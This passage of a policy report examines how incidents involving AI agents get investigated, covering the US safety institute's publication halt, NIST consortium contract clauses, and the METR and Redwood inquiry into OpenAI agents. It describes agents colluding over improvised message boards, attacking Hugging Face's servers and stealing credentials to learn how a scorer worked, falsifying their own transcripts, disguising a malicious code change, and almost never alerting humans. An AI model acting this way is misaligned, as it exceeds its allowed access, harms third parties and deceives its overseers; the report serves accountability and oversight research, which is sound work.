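White House officials were reportedly worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic. The concern had some basis, since it would have been awkward for a director who had recently worked there to sign a report on a failure of Claude. But Burns had given up his Anthropic equity to take the job, and a written rule recusing him from cases involving his former employers could have dealt with the remaining conflict and allowed the institute to keep its director.

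### The halt in publication

In early June 2026, administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told the institute to stop publishing its model assessments, according to unnamed sources cited by the Wall Street Journal. The halt was to last while the government implemented Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed on 2 June. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as a plan to protect federal systems from AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on AI security.

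Ted Budd, a Republican senator, pointed out that the order affects who controls test results. By his summary, it directs the Treasury and two security agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency, one of the two agencies, decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Budd (2026) asked the White House on 26 June to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible".

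In August, a group of Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the White House to explain how it assessed frontier models, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity* (2026). On 13 August, Khanna asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify the block on reports, the removal of documentation about the testing agreements and the changes of director, and gave him until 1 September to reply.

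Despite the halt, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on NIST's website in July. This is weak evidence of what would happen to a report on one of the five signatories, because Kimi K3 is Chinese, as are the DeepSeek models in the earlier published evaluations that Budd cited. The institute didn't depend on either company's goodwill, and the administration had a political interest in publicizing their models' weaknesses. A finding that embarrassed OpenAI or Google would put the institute's access and the government's industrial policy at risk.

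Less information has been available about the American models. Transformer noted in July that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, listed several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by the US one. The US institute may have found less, or it may have reported its findings privately.

In this case, the pressure against publication came from the government. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had spoken to officials about the importance of preserving the institute's power, and OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues for strengthening the institute through federal legislation. That support might not survive a serious failure, since it is easier for a company to support an office that tests its products than one that is investigating its accident. Still, the episode shows a limit of any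 agreement between the institute and a developer, because the White House could block a report even if the developer had promised never to do so.

Outsiders could request the five agreements under the US Freedom of Information Act, but the government has resisted a related request. In August 2026 Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for details of a separate voluntary framework under which the government reviews models before release. It sued the Commerce Department, the Treasury and two White House offices on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Commerce Department, one of the agencies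 sued, would also have to answer a request for the five agreements.

### Reporting to the White House

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), published on 8 November, revealed that the institute's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources, two former officials, asked not to be named, to protect current staff from repercussions. The article did not identify the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the institute. It is therefore unclear whether the staff are passing on routine updates or seeking approval for their conclusions.

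Supporters of the arrangement argue that working closer to the president could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument has some merit. Earlier in 2026, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Transformer found that the institute had been only peripherally involved. Its staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, but the results apparently had little influence on the decision. The institute might have had more influence with direct access to the president's advisers.

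White House backing could also help an investigator get answers. A White House request to keep new models from the UK institute was serious enough to require weeks of diplomacy. A developer would find it hard to ignore an equally serious request to preserve its logs.

The objection is that the same influence could affect the findings. An administration that wants American AI companies to dominate has a reason to soften a report on one of them, and one feuding with a developer has a reason to make a report harsher. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Those priorities could easily weaken an investigation into a chatbot that had harmed its users.

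The informality makes the problem worse because no written order sets out what the White House office can ask for. If one did, the institute's staff could cite it when they refused to change a conclusion. A formal reporting line could bring the same prominence and funding while leaving the findings to the investigators. The administration also has not explained how it will monitor companies' compliance with the voluntary White House accord of September, so the institute's role in that monitoring is uncertain.

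### Bills to put the institute in statute

Congress could give the institute a firmer position by passing a law. Tom's Hardware reported that lawmakers had introduced draft legislation by May 2026 but had passed none of it. The House Science Committee's bill to establish a NIST centre for AI followed in June. The Associated Press mentioned no new statute when it described the institute in November, and none appeared to be in force by December.

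A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to close the office or rewrite its mission. That would help with agreements meant to last for years, since a developer could expect the institute to still exist when an incident occurred. A statute would not by itself give investigators access to a transcript or let them publish a report. For that, Congress would have to give the institute the power to demand records and would have to protect its findings from interference. Otherwise, the institute would need the developers' consent in a contract and a promise from the White House not to interfere with the findings.

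## The NIST consortium contract, clause by clause

The most detailed public contract between NIST and AI companies is a template CRADA from December 2023. NIST wrote it for the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a research group of more than 280 organisations. The template covers the consortium's shared research, not the US institute's testing agreements with five developers. Still, its clauses on staff, data, publication and control give outsiders some idea of what NIST and a developer are willing to sign.

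On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium and gave it a new emphasis on measurement, innovation and adoption. Its members include Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk. By late July NIST had sent a draft amendment to every original member with an active agreement, according to its *AI Consortium FAQs*. In October NIST was still accepting new members, but it offered the current template only to qualifying applicants. The public clauses are therefore those of 2023, and the amendment may have changed some of them.

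One passage of the amended contract is public, because it is the only description of the consortium that members may use. It includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium", which is probably meant to stop companies from advertising NIST's approval. But most deployed models are commercial products, so a developer could cite the sentence to argue that the contract does not cover an inquiry into a failed model.

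### The statute behind the contract

NIST's authority to sign a CRADA comes from 15 U.S.C. 3710a, which covers agreements for "specified research or development efforts" that fit the laboratory's mission. An inquiry into a failure could qualify if the parties described it as research, for example as a study of why coding agents misuse access tokens. The head of the agency can reserve 30 days to disapprove an agreement or require changes, which could delay a CRADA negotiated after a failure by up to a month.

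The statute bars disclosure of a partner's trade secrets and confidential business information, with no fixed time limit. It gives weaker protection to information that the joint research produces. If that information would have been confidential had the partner supplied it, the laboratory's director may withhold it for up to five years, even from people who request it under the Freedom of Information Act.

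Suppose a developer gives NIST its internal figure for how often its agent ignores a command to stop. NIST can't publish that figure while it remains confidential. If NIST's staff measure the rate themselves during the joint research, the director may choose to withhold the result for up to five years. The developer would probably have withdrawn the model long before then. Because withholding is optional, NIST could promise in advance not to withhold findings about a serious incident.

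### Company staff and outside specialists

Clause 3.2 requires the parties to make "reasonable efforts". A company that ignored its part of the research plan altogether would probably fall short. But what is reasonable depends on the circumstances. After a serious failure, a company could plausibly argue that its engineers were too busy repairing the product to help NIST.

Under clause 3.3, each member names its project team, and a change to the team requires an amendment under clause 6.1. NIST applies this rule even to people who help informally or briefly. A new team member can't take part until NIST has returned a fully signed amendment.

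The rule helps protect confidential material because NIST knows who is handling it. In an investigation, though, it could keep out the most useful witnesses. A company is likely to send measurement researchers to a consortium on measurement, but an investigator would also want to question the engineers who were on duty when the model failed. NIST couldn't add those engineers to the team without the company's signature.

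Clause 3.4 bars outside contractors from seeing proprietary information unless they have a separate agreement. If NIST hired a forensic firm to reconstruct a failed run, the firm would need such an agreement before it could read the developer's logs. NIST could shorten the delay by agreeing on terms with a few firms in advance.

### What NIST may see and do with it

Clause 4.1 limits the disclosure of proprietary information to what the research plan requires, so the plan determines most of what NIST can see. A plan to compare evaluation methods might require test transcripts and access to a model, but would be unlikely to require customers' conversations or training records. The limit is reasonable from a developer's point of view, since its competitors belong to the same consortium.

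None of the six task groups that NIST announced in May investigates incidents. Their subjects include draft testing standards, templates for documenting models, and evaluation methods. The consortium's wider list of focus areas does include post-deployment monitoring, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026).

NIST plans another group on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents would discuss how to respond to incidents. This group's research plan would be the obvious place for NIST and the developers to bring records of real failures within the contract, but so far they have planned only discussions. NIST also intends to write voluntary principles for incidents in which agents exceed their assigned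 task during training or evaluation, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

Clause 5.3 forbids reverse engineering or altering the material that members contribute. Investigators could still change the model's input, for instance by rewording a request or removing a document. They would have more trouble finding out whether a safety filter had caused the failure, because switching off the filter could count as alteration, and probing it repeatedly to work out its rules could count as reverse engineering. They would need the company to switch off the filter for them, as OpenAI did with some of its protections in the 2025 safeguard tests.

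### Thirty days to review a publication

Clause 4.5 allows 30 days to review a publication for proprietary information. A company could use the review to ask NIST to remove a trade secret, but the clause wouldn't give it grounds to remove a finding merely for being embarrassing. The review is therefore much less restrictive than a general veto.

The explanation of a failure may be proprietary. For example, a filter might miss dangerous requests because it reads only the first 2,000 words of each message. Publishing that fact would explain the accident, but it would also reveal how the filter works and perhaps help people evade it. If NIST left it out, readers would learn that the filter had failed but not why. Someone has to weigh the public's interest in the explanation against the company's interest in secrecy, and a clause designed only to identify proprietary information is a poor way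 to do that.

Clause 4.6 excludes results on specific models that raise national security concerns, so NIST couldn't count on the consortium's ordinary publication procedure for a finding that a named model had broken into another company's servers. PolicyRisk reports that under the 2026 arrangements, NIST alone decides who may join any separate national security research groups, whose members must meet additional security requirements. An incident like the Hugging Face breach could easily be handled in one of these groups, out of public view.

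### From day 0 to day 31

A hypothetical case shows how the clauses would work together. A developer belongs to the task group on evaluation methods. Its research plan commits it to lend NIST a model that runs on the developer's own servers, send two named researchers to meetings and supply 500 transcripts from internal tests. It has delivered 300 and owes the other 200 on day 20.

On day 0 the same model, which a pharmacy chain uses to process orders, begins approving duplicate prescriptions, and several patients end up in hospital. On day 1 the developer gives notice under clause 6.2, which lets a member leave without cause on 30 days' notice. The contract ends on day 31.

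| By day 31, NIST could | Within the contract | Outside the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | The 200 missing test transcripts and the two researchers' planned work | Pharmacy transcripts, training records, interviews with engineers on duty |
| Use | The lent model and 300 transcripts, for the planned research | An altered model, or confidential records shared with a contractor who has no separate agreement |
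| Publish | Results of the planned research, after 30 days' review and without proprietary information | The company's confidential account of the failure |

The company has broken no term by leaving. NIST can still insist on the 200 transcripts, but the company may say that producing them during an emergency would take more than reasonable efforts. If they don't arrive on day 20, only 11 days remain before the contract ends, and a court is unlikely to settle the dispute in that time. The transcripts also come from tests, so they may reveal nothing about the pharmacy.

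Access to the model would be more useful. If the research plan covers tests of how the model handles conflicting information, NIST's staff could write orders resembling the pharmacy's and see whether the model approves duplicates. The pharmacy isn't a party to the contract, so unless it agreed to tell them what instructions its software added to each order, they would have to guess. They would also need to check that the company hadn't replaced the version it lent them with a repaired one. The company could switch off their access on day 31.

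The 30-day review period makes early publication almost impossible. To complete the review by day 31, NIST would have to send out a draft on day 1, when its staff had hardly begun work. If NIST sent the draft on day 25, the review would end on day 55, more than three weeks after the company had left. The statutory ban on disclosing the company's confidential information would still apply, and the company would have little reason to help NIST produce a publishable version.

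NIST might do better by asking for voluntary help on day 0, before the company's lawyers have settled on a strategy. Clause 6.2 doesn't prevent a company from cooperating more than it has to. But the company could withdraw that help at any time, including just as investigators begin to find something.

### Changing the contract for every member

Clause 6.1 lets NIST strengthen the contract before a failure. NIST can propose the same amendment to all members and end the agreement with any that refuses, so a developer that rejected the new term would have to leave the consortium.

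NIST asked members for such a change in 2026. The official notice, NIST (2026), said that existing members "may be asked" to sign amendments, while the agency's press release said that they "must" sign. NIST distributed drafts within about two months of the notice, so it can propose a new term to all members fairly quickly, although getting all the signatures may take longer.

The amendment also restricts what members say in public. They may describe the consortium only in wording NIST has approved, and they may repost announcements about it on social media only if NIST is the original source. NIST also asks members to submit opinion articles for clearance. After a failure, a university that had noticed warning signs during consortium research might hesitate to tell reporters about them. The restrictions give NIST more control over publicity, even if the developer wants the information to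 come out.

If NIST can use an amendment to regulate social media posts, it could also propose one that requires developers to preserve transcripts after an incident. The term would have to make sense for universities and local governments as well as frontier developers, so NIST could apply it only to members with deployed models.

The contract's penalty for refusing is weak. A company that left would lose its place in the consortium's research, including work on "zero drafts", which are early versions of standards that NIST passes to private standards bodies. A developer wouldn't want its competitors to shape those standards without it, but it might accept that to keep its incident records private, especially if it still had its own testing agreement with the US institute. NIST would also lose the company's contributions. In the pharmacy case, the threat would have very little effect after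 day 1, because the company had already decided to leave.

NIST could instead negotiate with each frontier developer separately. The template for its ordinary one-company contract, the *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), has an attached research plan and lets the parties set out exceptions and changes to the standard terms. NIST and a developer could therefore add detailed duties on transcripts and staff without asking hundreds of other organisations to agree. But each developer could press for a weaker version, whereas the consortium's uniform amendment gives everyone the same terms.

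### Examining data without receiving it

Some of the disputes over confidentiality would be easier to settle if investigators could analyse a company's records without taking possession of them. In March 2026 the US institute signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for this purpose. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes joint research, using OpenMined's open-source PySyft software, into evaluating AI systems when the data, model or test questions must stay confidential. The agreement doesn't give NIST access to any frontier developer's records, but the method could be useful in an investigation.

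In a typical PySyft arrangement, the analysis goes to the data:

1. The company keeps the real records on its own server and gives investigators a mock file with the same structure and invented contents.
2. The investigators write their analysis using the mock file and send the code to the company.
3. The company checks that the code won't reveal more than the two sides have agreed.
4. The server runs the code on the real records and returns only the permitted result.

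In the pharmacy case, the code could count how often the model approved an order after the software had warned of a duplicate, and compare the weeks before and after a model update. If the number rose from 4 to 310, investigators would have good reason to examine the update, and they would know this without seeing a patient's name. The same approach might reduce the delay over personal data that Google DeepMind's UK memorandum could cause, although data protection law would still apply to the analysis.

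The investigators may also need to keep their questions secret. If the developer knew which orders they would test, it could train the model to handle those orders without fixing the underlying fault. A double-blind evaluation hides the test from the developer and the model's inner workings from the tester. OpenMined reported one in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

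OpenMined also points to older privacy techniques that such systems can combine. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data. Secure multi-party computation lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. After an accident like the PocketOS deletion, this could in principle help Anthropic, Cursor and Railway compare their records of the same run. Differential privacy adds small random errors to results so that nobody can work out what any one person contributed. It suits statistics about thousands of users but would be unsuitable for explaining what happened in a single conversation.

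Even with these methods, NIST would have to trust the company, which could reject a reasonable query at the third step or leave important records off the server. If the company gave NIST a cryptographic hash of its logs (a short code calculated from their contents) on day 0, NIST could later check whether anyone had changed the logs, but not whether they were complete in the first place.

Investigators also need to know what to count. Someone reading fifty transcripts from the pharmacy might notice that the model approved duplicates only when a customer mentioned an earlier delivery, a pattern nobody would have thought to look for. PySyft could help investigators choose those fifty from many thousands, but they would still need the company's permission to read them.

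## The outside investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI let outsiders read its records soon after its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 29 July 2026 it agreed terms with Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that measures the capabilities and risks of frontier models, for an inquiry into the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, gives the findings and outlines the terms. It is probably the best public evidence of what a frontier developer will accept after its models have done harm.

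The incident began on 7 July, when OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that peaked between 11 and 13 July. These agents had already worked out the answers to their exercises by improper means, and they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could pass the answers off as legitimate. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day.

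The inquiry was private, and OpenAI was free to refuse it. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not deployed and says it never intended for production. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, but they ran without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests.

In one respect, the case was easier to investigate than most failures of a deployed product would be. OpenAI held nearly all the transcripts, and they came from tests, so nobody had to negotiate over customers' conversations. But OpenAI also had more reason to keep the records from competitors, because they could reveal how it had trained an unreleased model.

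### The terms of the inquiry

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR conducted the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR. Greenblatt had already questioned OpenAI in public. Fortune (2026) reported that, shortly before the inquiry began, he posted a list of 13 points to investigate, including whether the two models had colluded. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

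OpenAI set the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July, the day of the last significant attack on Hugging Face. Within those dates, the two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what was OpenAI using them for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
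6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones that METR had proposed in a blog post the day before the agreement. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which gave it a chance to put some of the blame on the test. It was still a good question, because ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be attacked in the intended way, and the investigators found that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

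Everything else was out of scope, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The agreement also left out three subjects from METR's blog post: whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training.

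The investigators asked to speak to researchers working on the incident, and interviewed nine in some depth. They describe no interviews with the security staff who had been on duty before the incident. On 27 June, according to OpenAI, a monitoring alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. An inquiry into how OpenAI handled the incident would have started with those staff, but the agreed questions were about the agents.

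The investigators could use GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, including a version without the hacking filters that had initially hindered their work. They couldn't use the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking the model away was a sensible precaution after it had broken into another company, but it prevented the investigators from repeating the episode under different conditions. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask the company for each set of records.

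### Three visits and a growing set of records

The original plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, which brought the total to six days.

| Visit | Main records available | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries; later, about 200 more transcripts and the full 1.2 million entries | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
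| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, about 285 in all, with more time and faster processing | Transcripts covered only a minority of the activity behind the attack |
| 15–16 August | A further set of 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first | Records covered a bit over 90 per cent of message-board activity from 7 to 13 July |

OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the investigators couldn't tell how much the search had missed. On 3 August, the investigators proposed a broader collection but said they could proceed without it if their report described the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option because assembling the full records would have taken much longer.

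To measure the gap, the investigators then picked messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Of 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, they could trace only three to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and found that roughly 30 per cent could be traced. It then searched for every agent that had used the main message board during the incident and gave the investigators the transcripts it found. When the investigators ran the same check on 100 messages from the larger set, they found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more.

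The investigators learned during the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. Even an honest report based on the first selection would have missed the falsification.

The investigators had no right to the extra records. They had leverage because they could publicly report the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back to address the limitations noted in their drafts. This worked because OpenAI wanted a convincing report. A company willing to accept a weak one could have ended the inquiry after two days.

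### OpenAI's control over the published text

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could give a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. This power was much broader than the right of review in NIST's consortium contract, which covers only proprietary information.

The two sides negotiated wording to show readers where OpenAI had removed something. The investigators also state at the top of the report that, except where they note it, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This is a useful safeguard because readers can see how much the investigators think the deletions matter. But it covers only conclusions on the seven agreed questions, so it would still be true if OpenAI had removed a fact about the model's training that would have been important to a different inquiry.

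One deletion concerned how OpenAI trained and used the internal model. Others removed figures and part of a statistical method. OpenAI also limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private version had more than a hundred, so they had to paraphrase many of the rest. Readers therefore have less evidence for judging, for instance, the finding that agents often reasoned about evading automated checks but rarely about evading people.

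OpenAI's feedback went beyond confidential details, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They acknowledge that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders into future investigations affected their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but it shows that a company can influence a report without making any threat.

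OpenAI did review the drafts quickly. It returned its first comments on the initial draft within a day and on the second within five days, and it finished reviewing the last version five days after receiving it. The whole inquiry took 28 days from agreement to publication, less than the single 30-day review in NIST's contract.

### Dependence on GPT-5.6 Sol

The final set contained about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, which was too much for three people to read in six days. They had GPT-5.6 Sol search the records, sort messages and write summaries, then checked what they could by hand. Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

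Sol made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. It left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was summarising. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and had given the change a harmless-looking description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked Sol to review the case again, it suggested the first summary might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

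Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them but couldn't rule that out. A model from another developer would have had less in common with the agents under investigation, but OpenAI would probably have objected to sending confidential transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's computers could have avoided that problem, though it might have done the work less well.

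More time would also have helped. In the last stage, the investigators ran twelve automated searches over the full set of transcripts but had too little time to make much use of the results from three of them. One of those three looked for sophisticated attempts to evade security checks, which was directly relevant to their fifth question.

Computing power was nearly as important as permission to read the records. OpenAI raised the investigators' processing limit from 40 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. Under the original limit, they would have processed far fewer of the transcripts.

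### Falsified records and excluded dates

Some agents had learned to make their transcripts show a false command or result, to convince the scorer that they had solved their tasks properly. The investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the set. Every case they found was a small and obvious test, but they couldn't rule out subtler falsification.

The investigators needed a second source to compare with the transcripts, and the message board partly served as one. A cryptographic hash of the logs would not have solved this problem, because these records were already false when the system wrote them.

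OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it, so agents could have deleted or changed messages before then. The investigators thought this unlikely, but they had no transcripts from the days just before the copy because the agreed period ended on 13 July. The end date therefore also limited what they could verify about events within the period.

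The investigators also had few records from before 7 July. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the service that hosted an earlier message board, and it told the investigators that this had erased the old messages. OpenAI's own report says that the company preserved the old service's storage when taking the service offline, so the messages may still exist. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the replacement, and otherwise relied on OpenAI's assurance that they had missed no critical steps.

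The excluded events were serious. On 19 July agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. In May, OpenAI's agents had turned DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, into a message board for sharing ways to cheat. Two outside researchers discovered this in late August, according to The Next Web. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. The METR and Redwood team could not have been expected to investigate the wiki activity, since it fell outside the dates their investigation covered and they had agreed not to ask whether the July behaviour was part of a pattern.

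### OpenAI's own report and CrowdStrike's work

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day as the outside investigators published theirs. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the investigators' is 91 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI had reviewed the investigators' drafts and used their work in its own analysis. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

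OpenAI covered a longer period, from the first warning signs in spring to its response in late July. It described the damage to its own systems, the alerts it had missed and its plans for better containment, monitoring and training. It also came closest to explaining why the agents behaved as they did. In one training task, for example, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to touch.

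This explanation is plausible and fairly damaging, but it comes from OpenAI, which selected the examples and drew the charts. The outside team confirmed much of what the agents did in July, but no outside investigator has publicly confirmed why they had learned to do it.

The two reports also disagree about why the agents carried out the attack. OpenAI describes it mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions, but the investigators concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mostly trying to learn about the scorer. The difference affects the remedy, since better protection for the answers would not have removed the motive to learn about the scorer.

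The reports are harder to reconcile on falsified records. OpenAI says none of the manipulation attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see", but the investigators found altered results in transcripts OpenAI gave them. OpenAI may have been referring to a different set of logs, but readers can't tell. If the two teams had seen each other's drafts, they could have cleared this up before publication.

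OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, as one of several advisers to check key findings and suggest improvements, but did not specify which findings CrowdStrike had checked. OpenAI also described CrowdStrike as one of the experts it retained to assist its lawyers. American companies often hire forensic firms this way because it may let them keep the results confidential in later lawsuits. CrowdStrike may have examined the security failures more closely than METR did, but the public has only OpenAI's short description of CrowdStrike's work.

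### The dispute over independence

The New York Times covered the inquiry under a headline about watchdogs on "a short leash". The article quoted Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research non-profit. She argued that intellectual property was a poor reason to restrict outsiders, since they get access to systems at nuclear and aviation companies, which also have secrets, and said, "It can be done for A.I. providers".

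Her comparison is persuasive on secrecy, which other industries have found ways to manage. It is less helpful on how to get access, because public air accident investigators have legal powers and METR had only an invitation.

A broader objection is that OpenAI had too much control over the investigation. It set the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the records and could delete anything from the report. It will also decide whether to invite the same people again. A company with those powers can keep an inquiry from examining its worst mistakes without changing any conclusions. The excluded subjects included the decision not to stop the test in June and the training that may have encouraged the behaviour.

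OpenAI's defenders can reply that it had no duty to admit outside investigators and had good legal reasons not to. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in the week the reports appeared, and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios. OpenAI still showed outsiders more than a thousand transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, which developers usually keep secret, and twice extended the inquiry when the investigators pointed out gaps. Wijk and colleagues praised its staff as forthcoming and called the exercise "an excellent precedent".

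The published findings also suggest that OpenAI didn't use its redaction power simply to protect its reputation, since they include details that a company trying to hide embarrassing material would probably have removed first. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined the attack once it was under way. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did so.

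This is a good answer to the charge of bad faith, but less so to the charge that the investigators depended on OpenAI. METR needs developers' goodwill to do this kind of work, and its staff admitted thinking about future invitations while editing the report. If developers had agreed beforehand to admit investigators after any serious incident, METR would have had less reason to worry that a harsh report would keep it out of the next investigation.

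### The access a root-cause investigation needs

Before the inquiry, METR published a blog post describing a much deeper investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the access such an investigation would require. The table compares that access with what OpenAI provided.

| Access on METR's list | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
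|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or environments in which to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for the main week; no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Ability to search training data with AI classifiers | None described; training was out of scope |
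| For the deepest inquiries, experiments that remove parts of the training data | None described; training was out of scope |

The first and last two items would let investigators test an explanation instead of merely finding one that fits the transcripts. Suppose they suspected that the internal model attacked other systems because training had rewarded it for getting round obstacles. They could proceed in four steps:

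1. Give the model an impossible task in a secure replica of the test and record how often it tries to break out.
2. Repeat the test with a solvable task, and again without the message board, to see which conditions make a difference.
3. Search the training data for cases in which the model received a reward for breaking out or for similar behaviour.
4. Train a copy without those cases and run the first test again.

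If the copy broke out much less often, the investigators would have strong evidence about the cause. The last step would be expensive because it means repeating part of the model's training, using the developer's engineers and computers. The first three steps would cost less and could still show whether OpenAI's explanation was sound.

They would also have been possible in principle, because OpenAI had moved the internal model into restricted storage, where investigators could have studied it later under tight security. METR accepted that a full inquiry could take weeks or months and suggested that a narrower one could supply basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI fits this narrower first stage, but its terms did not provide for a second stage.

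### The absence of the two government institutes

There is no public sign that the UK or US institute took part in the investigation, or that either government invoked its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI says those who helped with its response included CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood, Hugging Face, its outside lawyers, and JFrog, which makes a software tool that the agents exploited. It does not name either institute among them, though it may have briefed them privately.

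The public bodies known to have been involved were law enforcement and consumer protection agencies. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission became involved later.

The UK institute had relevant experience. Wijk and colleagues cite its account of unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing as part of their evidence that other companies' agents had also improvised message boards. After the safeguard tests of 2025, its staff could probably have done much of METR's analysis. But its memorandum gave it no claim to the transcripts, so it would have had to negotiate from the same weak position as METR.

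Money would also have been a difficulty for the US institute. The $400,000 in free credits paid for six days of analysis on one incident and equals 4 per cent of the institute's annual budget. OpenAI might have offered the institute the same credits, but the institute would then have relied on a gift from the company it was investigating.

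## Two incidents that turned on who was told, and when

On 28 July 2026, the day before METR and OpenAI agreed terms for the Hugging Face inquiry, the UK institute discovered that agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. Almost six weeks earlier, an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Australian government heard nothing about it until September.

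In both cases, the organisation that ran the agents also had the best record of what they did. Everyone else had to wait for it to notice the problem and tell them.

| | UK institute's test | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the agents | The UK institute | OpenAI |
| First unsanctioned action | 25 July | 18 June |
| When that organisation found out | 28 July | August |
| When it told those affected | By 4 August | 10 September |
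| Who told the public, and when | The institute, 4 August | The prime minister, late September |

### A failure in the institute's own test

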